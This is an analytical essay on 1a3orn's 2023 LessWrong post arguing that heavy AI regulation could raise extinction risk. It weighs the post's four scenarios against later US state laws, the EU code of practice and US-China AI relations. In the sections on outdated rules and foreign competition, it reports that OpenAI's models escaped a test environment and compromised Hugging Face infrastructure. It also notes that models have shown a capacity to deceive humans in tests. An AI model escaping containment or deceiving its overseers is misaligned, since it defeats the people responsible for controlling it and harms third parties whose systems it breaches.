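# 1a3orn's "Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk"

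## What the post is and what it set out to do

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a set of four very short stories that the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn posted on 4 July 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early argument about the dangers of advanced AI. In each story, a government writes rules to make AI safer, but the rules leave people worse protected. Extinction risk here means the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. 1a3orn and many others on the forum write "x-risk", short for existential risk, which strictly also covers outcomes where some people survive but humanity's prospects are permanently and drastically reduced.

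In "Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk", 1a3orn takes for granted, as supporters of regulation do, that the goal is to prevent extinction, and tells stories about how heavy regulation could work against it. This differs from the familiar complaint that AI rules cost too much and guard against a danger that may not exist.

LessWrong readers liked the post, or at least thought it worthwhile. An archive listing on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, shows it posted at 17:32 UTC, with 227 points and 32 comments. It had the highest score of the posts listed for that day, and the next highest had 70 points.

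The public knows 1a3orn only through their writing, much of which is technical. *EfficientZero* explains a game-playing program that reached 116% of the human median score after about two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games. The previous best method had reached about 41%. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn asked whose predictions had held up better in a debate that began in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder. They had disagreed over whether an AI might improve itself far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. A more recent post, *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), classifies the odd language in the written reasoning of large language models (LLMs).

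Of 1a3orn's other pieces, *Propaganda or Science*, from later in 2023, is closest in subject to the four stories. It concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter; 1a3orn calls them "open source". The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had published a paper arguing that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release this way, partly because they might help someone make a biological weapon. 1a3orn checked the paper's citations for the biological weapons claim and concluded that none gave good evidence for it. So 1a3orn is a technically informed critic who likes open-weight models, which is useful context for a story in which 1a3orn laments their loss.

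### The argument over regulation in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological dangers, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. People in the debate call such a halt a pause, whether it is temporary or indefinite. A week later Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide pause in *Time*.

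The companies kept training. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for national and international regulation at a US Senate hearing, including licences that the government could revoke. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reported the hearing in *AI #12*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, alongside draft European rules that, on Mowshowitz's reading, would have amounted to a ban on open-source models. Licensing here means a rule that forbids anyone to train or release certain models without government permission. Such rules usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and usually measure them by compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, which engineers often count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs.

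Many people on LessWrong welcomed all this because they thought that alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, was going too slowly, and that anything that slowed the rest of the field would give it more time. Trust in governments had little to do with it. A user writing as "Norman Borlaug" made the case for slowing the field most directly in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, which recommended deliberate overregulation. Borlaug described the community's existing plan as placing a few alignment researchers inside the leading laboratories and hoping that they finished before their colleagues did. Borlaug thought the plan was worth pursuing but that it would be unwise to rely on it.

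The same reasoning appeared whenever someone on the forum argued against regulation. An earlier post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, had argued that governments are too incompetent, and too beholden to special interests, to help. One commenter replied that regulation slows progress even when officials do it badly. The commenter granted that regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, is real, but added that even a captured regulator would limit how many companies could build advanced AI.

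If regulation helps by delaying AI, a badly designed rule may work nearly as well as a well-designed one, so listing bureaucratic mistakes proves very little. 1a3orn needed to show that some of those mistakes would make extinction more likely.

Others raised related worries that summer. In *AI #17*, Mowshowitz discussed President Biden's and Senator Chuck Schumer's interest in AI, and feared rules that would stifle everyday uses while doing nothing about extinction. Six days after 1a3orn's post, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. Howard's argument was chiefly about power and an open society, while 1a3orn linked both ineffective rules and concentrated power to extinction.

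### Four scenes and a conditional claim

1a3orn labels the scenes (a) to (d). Three are dialogues between tired people: Alice and Alex, Barbara and Brian, and Darren and David. Scene (c) instead reads like a summary of several years' news. After each scene, 1a3orn comments briefly in their own voice, sometimes with a real-world comparison and sometimes with a hedge. Scenes (a) and (b) feature a fictional US agency called the AI and ML Safety Administration, or AMSA.

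The mechanisms are these:

- In (a), a company's safety team has to spend its time satisfying out-of-date rules, and so has none left for the danger that one of its members actually fears.
- In (b), the AMSA rations compute, and its procedures suit large, well-connected firms better than a small group doing interpretability, which is research into a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does.
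- In (c), a frightened United States bans most AI work, and the research carries on in countries that care less about safety.
- In (d), a licensing law does away with useful open-weight models, and everyone has to buy from the few companies that are pushing AI's abilities forward fastest.

1a3orn qualifies these scenes more than the title suggests. They have "excessive detail" and are archetypes more than predictions. 1a3orn does not expect all of them to happen and says that some are mutually exclusive by design, but does not specify which. The most likely pair is (c) and (d), since a country could hardly shut down its AI labs and also let three of them take over its economy.

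If heavy regulation passes, 1a3orn would "strongly expect" at least two of the four dynamics to occur. 1a3orn gives no probability for this and doesn't define "heavy"; the rules in the scenes range from a safety check before release to a near-total ban. The forecast could also come true with only small effects. For example, a company that lost a week of safety work to paperwork would count as an instance of (a), even if the delay made no difference.

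The forecast is also weaker than the claim that regulation makes extinction more likely on balance. That claim would require extinction to be more probable with heavy regulation than without it, and 1a3orn never compares the two probabilities. The title allows for other ways in which regulation reduces the risk, though readers could miss this. In a comment under the post, 1a3orn said it was not an attempt at a complete case against AI regulation.

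The post also tells readers to consider, before proposing a fix for one of the problems, whether the fix would run into "similar problems in the same class". For example, if someone responds to (a) by proposing that the AMSA update its rules every year, the people writing the updates would still answer to the same Congress and coalition of interests that produced the bad rules, and they would know no more about next year's models. It is fair to ask readers to think twice in this way, and LessWrong readers put the same question to proposals for controlling an AI. But presuming that a fix will have these problems goes too far, because that presumption would count against every public agency, including those that do their jobs tolerably well.

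1a3orn never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" in the post, although people often use it for arguments of this sort. Only (d) comes close to describing it, where Darren complains that the public handed the big companies a monopoly because those companies promised to make AI safe. In (b), the officials favour firms that they know and regard as national assets, and nobody needs to have lobbied them. The rules in (a) help no company, and the law in (c) ruins the industry. An entirely independent regulator could therefore still produce three of the four outcomes.

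The post also leaves out an international agreement. The law in (c) is a national ban, which one country passes in a panic and cannot enforce abroad. Advocates of a pause have often wanted instead a halt that the main AI powers negotiate and verify together. Whatever (c) may prove about a national ban, applying it to an international halt would take further argument.

### Why stories?

1a3orn explained the choice of fiction in a comment replying to a comparison between AI and aviation. The comment says that everyone has something like a language model, a "babbler", which is trained by reading and predicts how events will unfold the way autocomplete finishes a sentence. In 1a3orn's view, LessWrong was full of stories about AI going wrong but had almost none about AI policy going wrong, so its readers found the first kind of disaster much easier to imagine. Their confidence in regulation might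 therefore reflect only a gap in what they had read. 1a3orn offered the four scenes as a small part of the missing training data.

There is some evidence that few supporters of AI regulation had worked out how it might increase extinction risk. Somewhat later, in the comments on another LessWrong post, *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, one commenter protested that supporters knew perfectly well how often regulation misfires, but thought an unregulated world even more doomed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, disagreed. Ngo did not think that people who wanted regulation to reduce x-risk had thought much about how regulatory capture might make the problem worse, and had seen little writing on it. That is one person's impression, but Ngo was well placed to have one, and supporters could know that regulation often misfires without having worked out how a particular rule might.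 *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* did already include a short story in which companies pass off a dangerous new model as a minor update to avoid certifying it again, and a commenter linked to it beneath 1a3orn's post within the hour.

Despite that gap, a story is a reasonable way to challenge the belief that a safety law can at worst be useless, because a single coherent counterexample is enough to upset a universal belief. Readers can check each step of the story, such as whether a manager would really move a worried researcher onto the legally required task, or whether the law would still be out of date by then. The outcome in (a) follows from ordinary motives rather than villainy, which makes it harder to dismiss. Each scene also suggests something to measure, such as how safety teams divide their hours or where researchers move after a ban.

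A story's coherence doesn't show how often events like those in it would happen, because the author picks the facts. An equally coherent story could have the AMSA's delay give Alice the extra month in which she finds the flaw. Vivid detail makes frequency even harder to judge. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a plainer one that contains it, though every added detail can only lower the odds. 1a3orn's warning about excessive detail shows some awareness of this effect but doesn't undo it.

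1a3orn wanted readers to be equally trained on both kinds of failure, but this training analogy has a weakness. Equal training helps people recognise both kinds but is bad for estimating how likely each is. A person who had read as many accounts of plane crashes as of car crashes would recognise both but badly misjudge which to fear on the way to work. To estimate well, readers would need stories in proportion to how often the events occur, and the two sides dispute those proportions.

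The scenes also can't show whether regulation raises or lowers the risk of extinction overall, even if all their mechanisms are real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a licensing law adds two percentage points to the chance of extinction by diverting safety staff and strengthening the leading companies, but subtracts five by slowing everyone down. Every mechanism 1a3orn warned about would have operated, and the law would still have made extinction less likely. If the numbers were reversed, the same mechanisms would have operated, but the law would have made extinction more likely.

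The four scenarios also stop short of extinction. AI kills people only in an imaginary Christopher Nolan thriller at the start of (c), in which everyone on Earth drops dead within the same five seconds. The film frightens the country into its ban. The reader has to supply the last step, from neglected safety work or overly powerful companies to human extinction. That step is short for readers who already think unaligned AI is likely to kill everyone, but for others it is most of what needs to be argued.

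The stories could not meet the standards 1a3orn set in *Propaganda or Science*. There 1a3orn insisted that a claim about the danger of open models needs evidence of what the models add to what people can already find elsewhere, objected to an experiment that had no control group, and wrote that "more than zero evidence is not a sound basis of policy". The control group for Alice's company would be the same company, under the same commercial pressure, in a country without AMSA.

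## How rules could divert safety work and shut out small research groups

### Alice runs out of time

In scene (a), Alice works on the alignment and safety team of a company that wants to launch a new model. The law requires the AMSA to approve a risk assessment first. The AMSA has refused because the model is slightly worse than the previous version at recognising faces, mostly those of people with partly shaved heads, facial tattoos or heavy piercings, and the law has equity clauses that cover this. Alice and her manager, Alex, agree that the flaw hardly matters. Alex would prefer that she not say so in an email.

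Alice is worried about something else the model might be able to do. It has passed the standard safety checks, but Congress enacted the regulations before anyone had invented "Ilya's Abductor", a fictional technique that the new model presumably uses. She has spent two months looking for dangers and a colleague has spent one, but neither has found any. Getting models past the AMSA is part of the safety team's job, so Alex tells her to work only on fixing the face recognition or be fired.

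Alex's boss would probably have wanted Alice to stop even without the AMSA. The boss was understanding for three weeks, impatient for the next three and increasingly irritated after that. Without the AMSA, the company could also have launched at once, with the dangerous capability (if there is one) still undiscovered. But the law adds a respectable reason to end Alice's search, because Alex can call her reassignment safety work. Alex also proposes to transplant the face recognition from the old model, so the company might release something different from what Alice examined.

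In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, 1a3orn expects misdirected effort to be "far more universal" in reality than in the dialogue, and only moderately better hidden. One of 1a3orn's reasons is that AI safety has nearly as many theories as theorists, so most experts will disagree with whichever theory a legislature picks. But this counts against voluntary safety work too, because if nobody knows what helps, Alice's hunch may be as misguided as the equity clauses. The argument also has to assume that people close to a model choose safety work better than legislators do. That is plausible here, since Alice has studied this model and Congress wrote its rules before the model existed. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that detailed mandates for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law, as has happened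 with Alice's standard safety checks.

A small calculation helps to show when such a law would reduce safety work overall. It is an illustration, and not 1a3orn's. Suppose a law moves *m* hours a week from a company's ordinary safety work to tasks that the law requires, and that an hour on those tasks does a fraction *v* as much good as an hour of ordinary safety work. The company then loses the equivalent of *m*(1 − *v*) hours. Suppose the law also leads the company to hire people who do *a* extra hours of ordinary safety work. Total safety work falls when

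*m*(1 − *v*) > *a*.

If 40 hours move to tasks worth a quarter as much, the company loses the equivalent of 30 hours of safety work. If new staff add 10 hours, it is still 20 short. If they add 30, it breaks even, and if they add more, the law has increased safety work despite its badly chosen tasks. If the tasks were better, worth three-quarters as much as the ordinary work, the company would lose only 10 hours' worth, which 10 hours from new staff would make up.

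So the story works only if the safety budget is more or less fixed and the required tasks are poorly chosen. Alice's case is extreme on both counts, since her whole week goes to a nearly worthless repair and nobody joins the team to take over her search. A company with no safety team would have no safety hours to lose, so even mediocre mandated work would be an improvement. The formula treats hours as interchangeable, which may make the law look better than it is. If Alice is the one person likely to find the flaw, three new colleagues may not make up for her absence.

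As real-world evidence for (a), 1a3orn invites readers to "consider IRBs", the institutional review boards that must approve most American research on human subjects. Congress required them in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Getting their approval can take a lot of work even when a study poses little danger. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for a study that would only observe how 43 veterans' clinics worked. Their staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months. One clinic's board exempted the study from review and another rejected it.

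The benefits are much harder to measure. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the research on these boards in 2011 and found no study that had measured how well they protect participants. The boards may still protect them, and few people would want to return to the rules that allowed the Tuskegee syphilis study.

Green's hours were taken from research, but for (a) to hold, rules must take hours from safety work. A closer match is what happened to a checklist programme that had cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by about two-thirds. In 2007 the federal office overseeing research ethics decided that the programme had needed fuller review and patients' consent, and data collection stopped until the office relented early the next year. This is only one case, and the interruption was temporary, but it is a real example of what 1a3orn has in mind, since a rule meant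 to protect patients interrupted work that was protecting them.

### Barbara's fourth draft

In scene (b), Barbara and Brian, who work outside the big companies, want to run an interpretability experiment that Brian calls "zero-risk". They need the AMSA's permission to use the compute, and it has again refused without saying why. Meanwhile, it approves huge runs for OpenMind and DeepAI, whose names parody real laboratories, and for the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril.

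Barbara suspects that the officials' regard for the large firms is only part of the reason. She thinks whoever wrote the rules had those firms' usual requests in mind, so a large firm gets a web form with most fields already filled in, while Barbara and Brian are about to start a fourth draft. 1a3orn writes in the heading that regulations favour the "legible-to-the-state", a phrase that recalls the anthropologist James C. Scott's argument that governments see best what fits their standard categories.

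Brian protests that the agency exists to fight x-risk, so it should support interpretability. Barbara replies that he wouldn't make that mistake about an AI, because alignment researchers worry that a system built to pursue a goal may not pursue it. She thinks the same of agencies. The coalition that created the AMSA wanted incompatible things, so the agency has no coherent purpose for Brian to appeal to. Instead, she says, "it has procedures". She adds that governments aren't "corrigible" either, using the field's word for an AI that lets people correct it.

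This explains why the AMSA might neglect its purpose, but not why its procedures would favour large firms. An agency that neglects its purpose could just as easily favour small groups, for example by approving every request below a certain size. Many interpretability experiments need far less compute than training a frontier model, so a rule like that might let Barbara and Brian start right away. Officials hurt them by designing the form around the biggest applicants and then making everyone fill it in.

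1a3orn gives a real example from American law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which the post misnames the National Environmental Protection Act. Since 1970 NEPA has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. 1a3orn says it has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar ones for renewables, which was broadly right. In 2005 Congress let some oil and gas drilling go ahead without a fresh review, including new wells at sites where someone had drilled within the previous five years. The provision did not cover geothermal wells, although they are drilled in much the same way.

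The gap has since narrowed for geothermal projects but widened for wind and solar. A law passed in June 2023, a month before the post, set deadlines for reviews and let agencies adopt one another's exemptions. The Bureau of Land Management used other agencies' exemptions in 2024 to speed up geothermal exploration. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures that cut reviews to at most 28 days for oil, gas, coal and geothermal projects, among others, but left out wind and solar.

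NEPA, a law meant to protect the environment, has gone easier on fossil fuels, though people dispute whether it is a fair comparison for AI regulation. The example also fits Barbara's explanation poorly. Congress and the Interior Department chose these exemptions because they wanted more drilling. Their goals differed from those of the people who passed NEPA, and later officials could choose differently, as they did for geothermal energy. A small AI research group facing a real AMSA might therefore do better to lobby for an exemption than to give up on the bureaucracy.

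### What the laws since then require

The main AI safety rules that American states and the European Union have adopted since 2023 don't look much like the AMSA. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the tests. An analysis for the California State Assembly called an earlier version of the bill "light-touch".

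New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow the same pattern. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European Commission, describes the European Union's code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

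| Rule | Who has the full duties | Main duties | Easier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow their own framework | Frontier developers with less revenue publish a basic report and report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Exempts academic AI research at New York's accredited colleges, and the Empire AI consortium |
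| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Sharing a model mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it |
| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Follow their own framework, test by state-of-the-art methods and report to the EU's AI Office before release | Small and medium-sized firms can submit less detailed reports |

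None of these rules requires a particular test or makes a company wait for an official to approve its model. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles licensing, but the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

Alice would be best off under the EU code. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", which is close to what she was doing. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discriminatory bias appears only in a longer list of things that might contribute to a systemic risk, so slight face-blindness would be unlikely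 to delay a launch. In the calculation, *v* for this part of the work should be close to 1.

The code also tells companies to give evaluation teams enough staff, compute and time, and suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Alice had already spent about twice that long on her search. A manager like Alex could end it and still comply with the code, but not if the tattoos were the reason given.

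California's SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report to the authorities, or to a colleague with the power to investigate, and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. After two months Alice has only a suspicion, so she might not qualify for the legal protection, and the law doesn't require Alex to give her more time.

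The worry about outdated rules has held up better. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) discusses an episode in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" dates from a draft about AI systems with specific purposes, and legislators didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. The definition apparently covers serious harm only to physical property, so on a literal reading OpenAI didn't have to report the episode, though it did. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with non-binding guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

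Alice complains about this sort of lag too, but in her case the regulations require useless work. The EU's definition risks requiring too little, which may leave officials uninformed but doesn't take up anyone's time.

A provision of SB 53 comes closer to discouraging Alice herself. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a company can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. Companies are also tempted to promise less in their own frameworks, because California can fine them up to $1 million for failing to follow them. The institute would replace the summaries with compulsory quarterly risk reports. These would make it harder for a company to stay ignorant of the risks, but the safety team would presumably have to write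 them.

The number of hours such duties take from other safety work is unknown. No AI company appears to have published figures on how its safety staff divided their time before and after these rules, or on how many people it hired because of them. The mechanism in (a) is still plausible, but nobody can fill in *m* and *a* to estimate its size without those figures.

Barbara and Brian wouldn't need permission, because none of the four rules rations compute and a small experiment would fall far below the thresholds. Those thresholds will catch more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. The revenue test would still spare small firms the heaviest state duties. Morrison Foerster's *New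 York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's law originally defined large developers by compute, before the legislature amended it to use revenue.

The EU is more exposed to this problem because its presumption starts at a tenth of the states' compute threshold and has no revenue test. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. If it does neither, small developers could face duties meant for OpenAI and Google, which would bring Europe somewhat closer to (b).

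Some of the new rules should help outside researchers. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to compute, although that part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it. The plan must include a process for choosing users and projects, so Barbara may have to fill out another form, but a refusal would leave her no worse off than before.

Under the EU code, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. But companies set the selection criteria, and the code's suggested qualifications for evaluation teams include a PhD, peer-reviewed publications or three years' relevant work. The code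 accepts equivalent experience, but a well-known institute will find that easier to prove than two people with an unusual idea.

An ordinary online interface may also be of little use to an interpretability group, which has to examine the model's internals. The code mentions access to a model's internal activations, but only "as appropriate". There seems to be no public count of how many outside groups have received access under the code or been refused it.

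## How bans could move AI abroad and licences could strengthen the leading companies

### America stops and others carry on

In scene (c), the imaginary Nolan thriller is a hit, and a frightened United States bans any AI work it isn't sure about. Anthropic and OpenAI close. Nobody may connect more than a handful of H100s, the Nvidia chips that the big laboratories were buying in 2023, so nobody in the country can train a large model. No American state or European body has passed anything like this law.

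Research continues in India, China and a few other countries, though people there become more careful about their public image. Some American researchers move to India or Australia, which the United States can't pressure because it needs both against China. The United States also loses influence because it has given up the decade's most important technology. After one to four years, AI is about as advanced as it was before the ban, but the people building it now work in the countries that *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* calls "most hostile to alignment and least concerned for safety". Meanwhile, Americans have done safety research on weak systems, and nearly all of it proves useless because those systems were so unlike the dangerous ones.

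1a3orn uses this scenario to argue that heavy regulation can "disempower the regulator". A government can inspect a lab, or order it to stop, only while the lab is on its territory or depends on something it controls. After the ban, the United States would have little say over whoever builds advanced AI next, unless it still controlled their chips.

1a3orn doubts that events would follow this exact course, but thinks something like it could happen if fear drives policy. For that to happen, other governments would have to stay out of the ban, and their researchers would have to catch up without American chips or models and take less care than the Americans would have. The safety research done during the ban would also have to be worthless.

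### Catching up without American help

One to four years looks about right for a ban in 2023. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. By the following spring, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, although the United States would keep far more compute. The best Chinese models are now some months behind the leading models. But DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies have had American models to learn from, whereas in (c) they might have neither the chips nor the models.

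The chips would be harder to replace. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output, according to Epoch AI, the research group that published these estimates.

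Other countries would only have to match what the American companies had trained before the ban, not Colossus 2. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 81,000 of them, running for three months at 40% of full speed, would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶. That is roughly ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4. A single Chinese site with Chinese chips could therefore repeat a frontier training run from 2023, but repeating one from late 2026 would be much harder.

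China's shortage of chips also depends on American export controls, which don't appear in (c). If Congress banned large clusters at home but let Nvidia keep selling abroad, the chips that American companies could no longer use might go to India or Australia, where the emigrants could start work almost at once. The events in 1a3orn's story could then happen faster than the story allows, while a ban with tighter export controls would slow them down.

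A halt would also cut off training material that Chinese developers get from US models. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation in mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

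People disagree about how much a halt in American development would slow Chinese companies. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. In either case, Chinese companies would keep the answers they had already collected from American models, which should help them approach the level at which the Americans stopped. With no new American models to copy, they would probably progress beyond that level more slowly than the Americans would have.

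1a3orn compares the world after the ban with the world just before it, and finds the same technology in worse hands. But judging the policy requires a comparison with the world as it would have been without a ban. If other countries take three years to reach the level American companies had reached before the ban, and those companies would have kept advancing during that time, the ban has delayed advanced AI by at least three years. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it and who leads at the end.

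1a3orn thinks the safety work would be wasted, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, largely agrees about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that slowing down then made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei thinks today's models are different, and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, 1a3orn's claim was reasonable when the post appeared but is now out of date, though it could still hold for a ban as crude as the one in (c), if closing the laboratories also took their models away from the people who needed to study them.

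The claim that other countries would be less careful is the hardest to test. Australia doesn't obviously belong among the countries most hostile to alignment, and researchers who emigrated there would bring their habits with them. American companies haven't set a very high standard either. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Shenzhen that November, President Xi urged safety coordination between China and the United States while President Trump opposed global rules. A leader's speech is weak evidence of what happens inside a laboratory, but it makes it harder to assume that China would be more reckless than the United States.

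### Bans that come with a treaty

People who want a slowdown now usually want it to include China. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains to newcomers why a slowdown by one country doesn't work and surveys ways the two countries could check on each other. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently second. They want the United States to get a mutual deal by threatening to hold back China's progress.

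The two governments have made only a small start. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and in November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement limits what anyone may train. Pressure over chips might get China to negotiate, but it also annoys China. Amodei's September plan combined international coordination with a request that Washington sell China no powerful AI chips, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how badly China received it.

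The closest real counterpart to the law in (c) is the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. According to their summary, it would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

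Unlike 1a3orn's law, the bill makes it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies and export controls. But the domestic pause would take effect even if none of these had succeeded. Casar acknowledged objections, including from some in the technology industry, to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Amodei would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). If negotiations failed, the United States would be in roughly the position 1a3orn describes, though with export controls to slow its rivals.

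The bill is also meant to be narrower than the fictional law. Casar said it wouldn't pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But its definitions are broad. Superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans, which many existing models have shown in tests. A cautious official could read these clauses much as 1a3orn's officials read the fictional law.

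In a poll that josefely quotes, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. This worry hasn't yet produced a law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, even though several employees of leading AI companies support it.

If it did pass, developers would need federal approval to release an advanced system once the pause ended. That would be a form of licensing, the starting point of scene (d).

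### How a licence becomes a monopoly

Darren, who has just lost his job, is drinking with David and remembers open-weight models. People could get one working in a robot dog within an hour. They could also inspect and alter the models, and they trained small ones for hundreds of special purposes.

Then, in 2025, Congress required a licence to train any model using more than a certain number of FLOPs. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what others do with them, so nobody could release a powerful open model and still meet the licence's conditions. Developers could offer useful models only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model online without downloading it. Everyone had to buy from the big companies, whose profits doubled. By the time of the conversation, three AI companies make more than half of all American manufactured goods by value. They also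 hand out food, keep the peace and more or less tell the government what to do.

The argument is weakest on how much of this the licence causes. David doubts that Darren ever had a chance against companies with billions to spend, and Darren himself says AI was already rewarding capital before the licence "poured gasoline" on the fire. Darren says the open models were mostly small, and a small model should fall below a FLOP threshold unless lawmakers set it very low. The thresholds in recent state laws would have exempted nearly everything he misses.

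In a later comment, 1a3orn agreed that the scene conflates two sets of harms, those of centralising power and those of banning open models. 1a3orn thought centralisation could affect extinction risk mostly through other evils familiar from history. Most of the comment was about open models. 1a3orn gave three arguments against banning them, whether directly or through a rule with the same effect, such as making developers liable for absolutely any harm a model causes.

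The most direct argument is that open models compete with companies such as OpenAI, so a ban gives more revenue to the organisations that are training the most powerful systems. This increases extinction risk if most of the risk comes from those organisations, which 1a3orn called a "big if". But competition from open models might also push those organisations to hurry, and it hasn't visibly left them short of money, since they have gone on building data centres the size of Colossus 2. The money that open models earn also doesn't necessarily go to people like Darren. Alibaba and other large companies make many of the leading open models, and they are trying to reach the frontier too.

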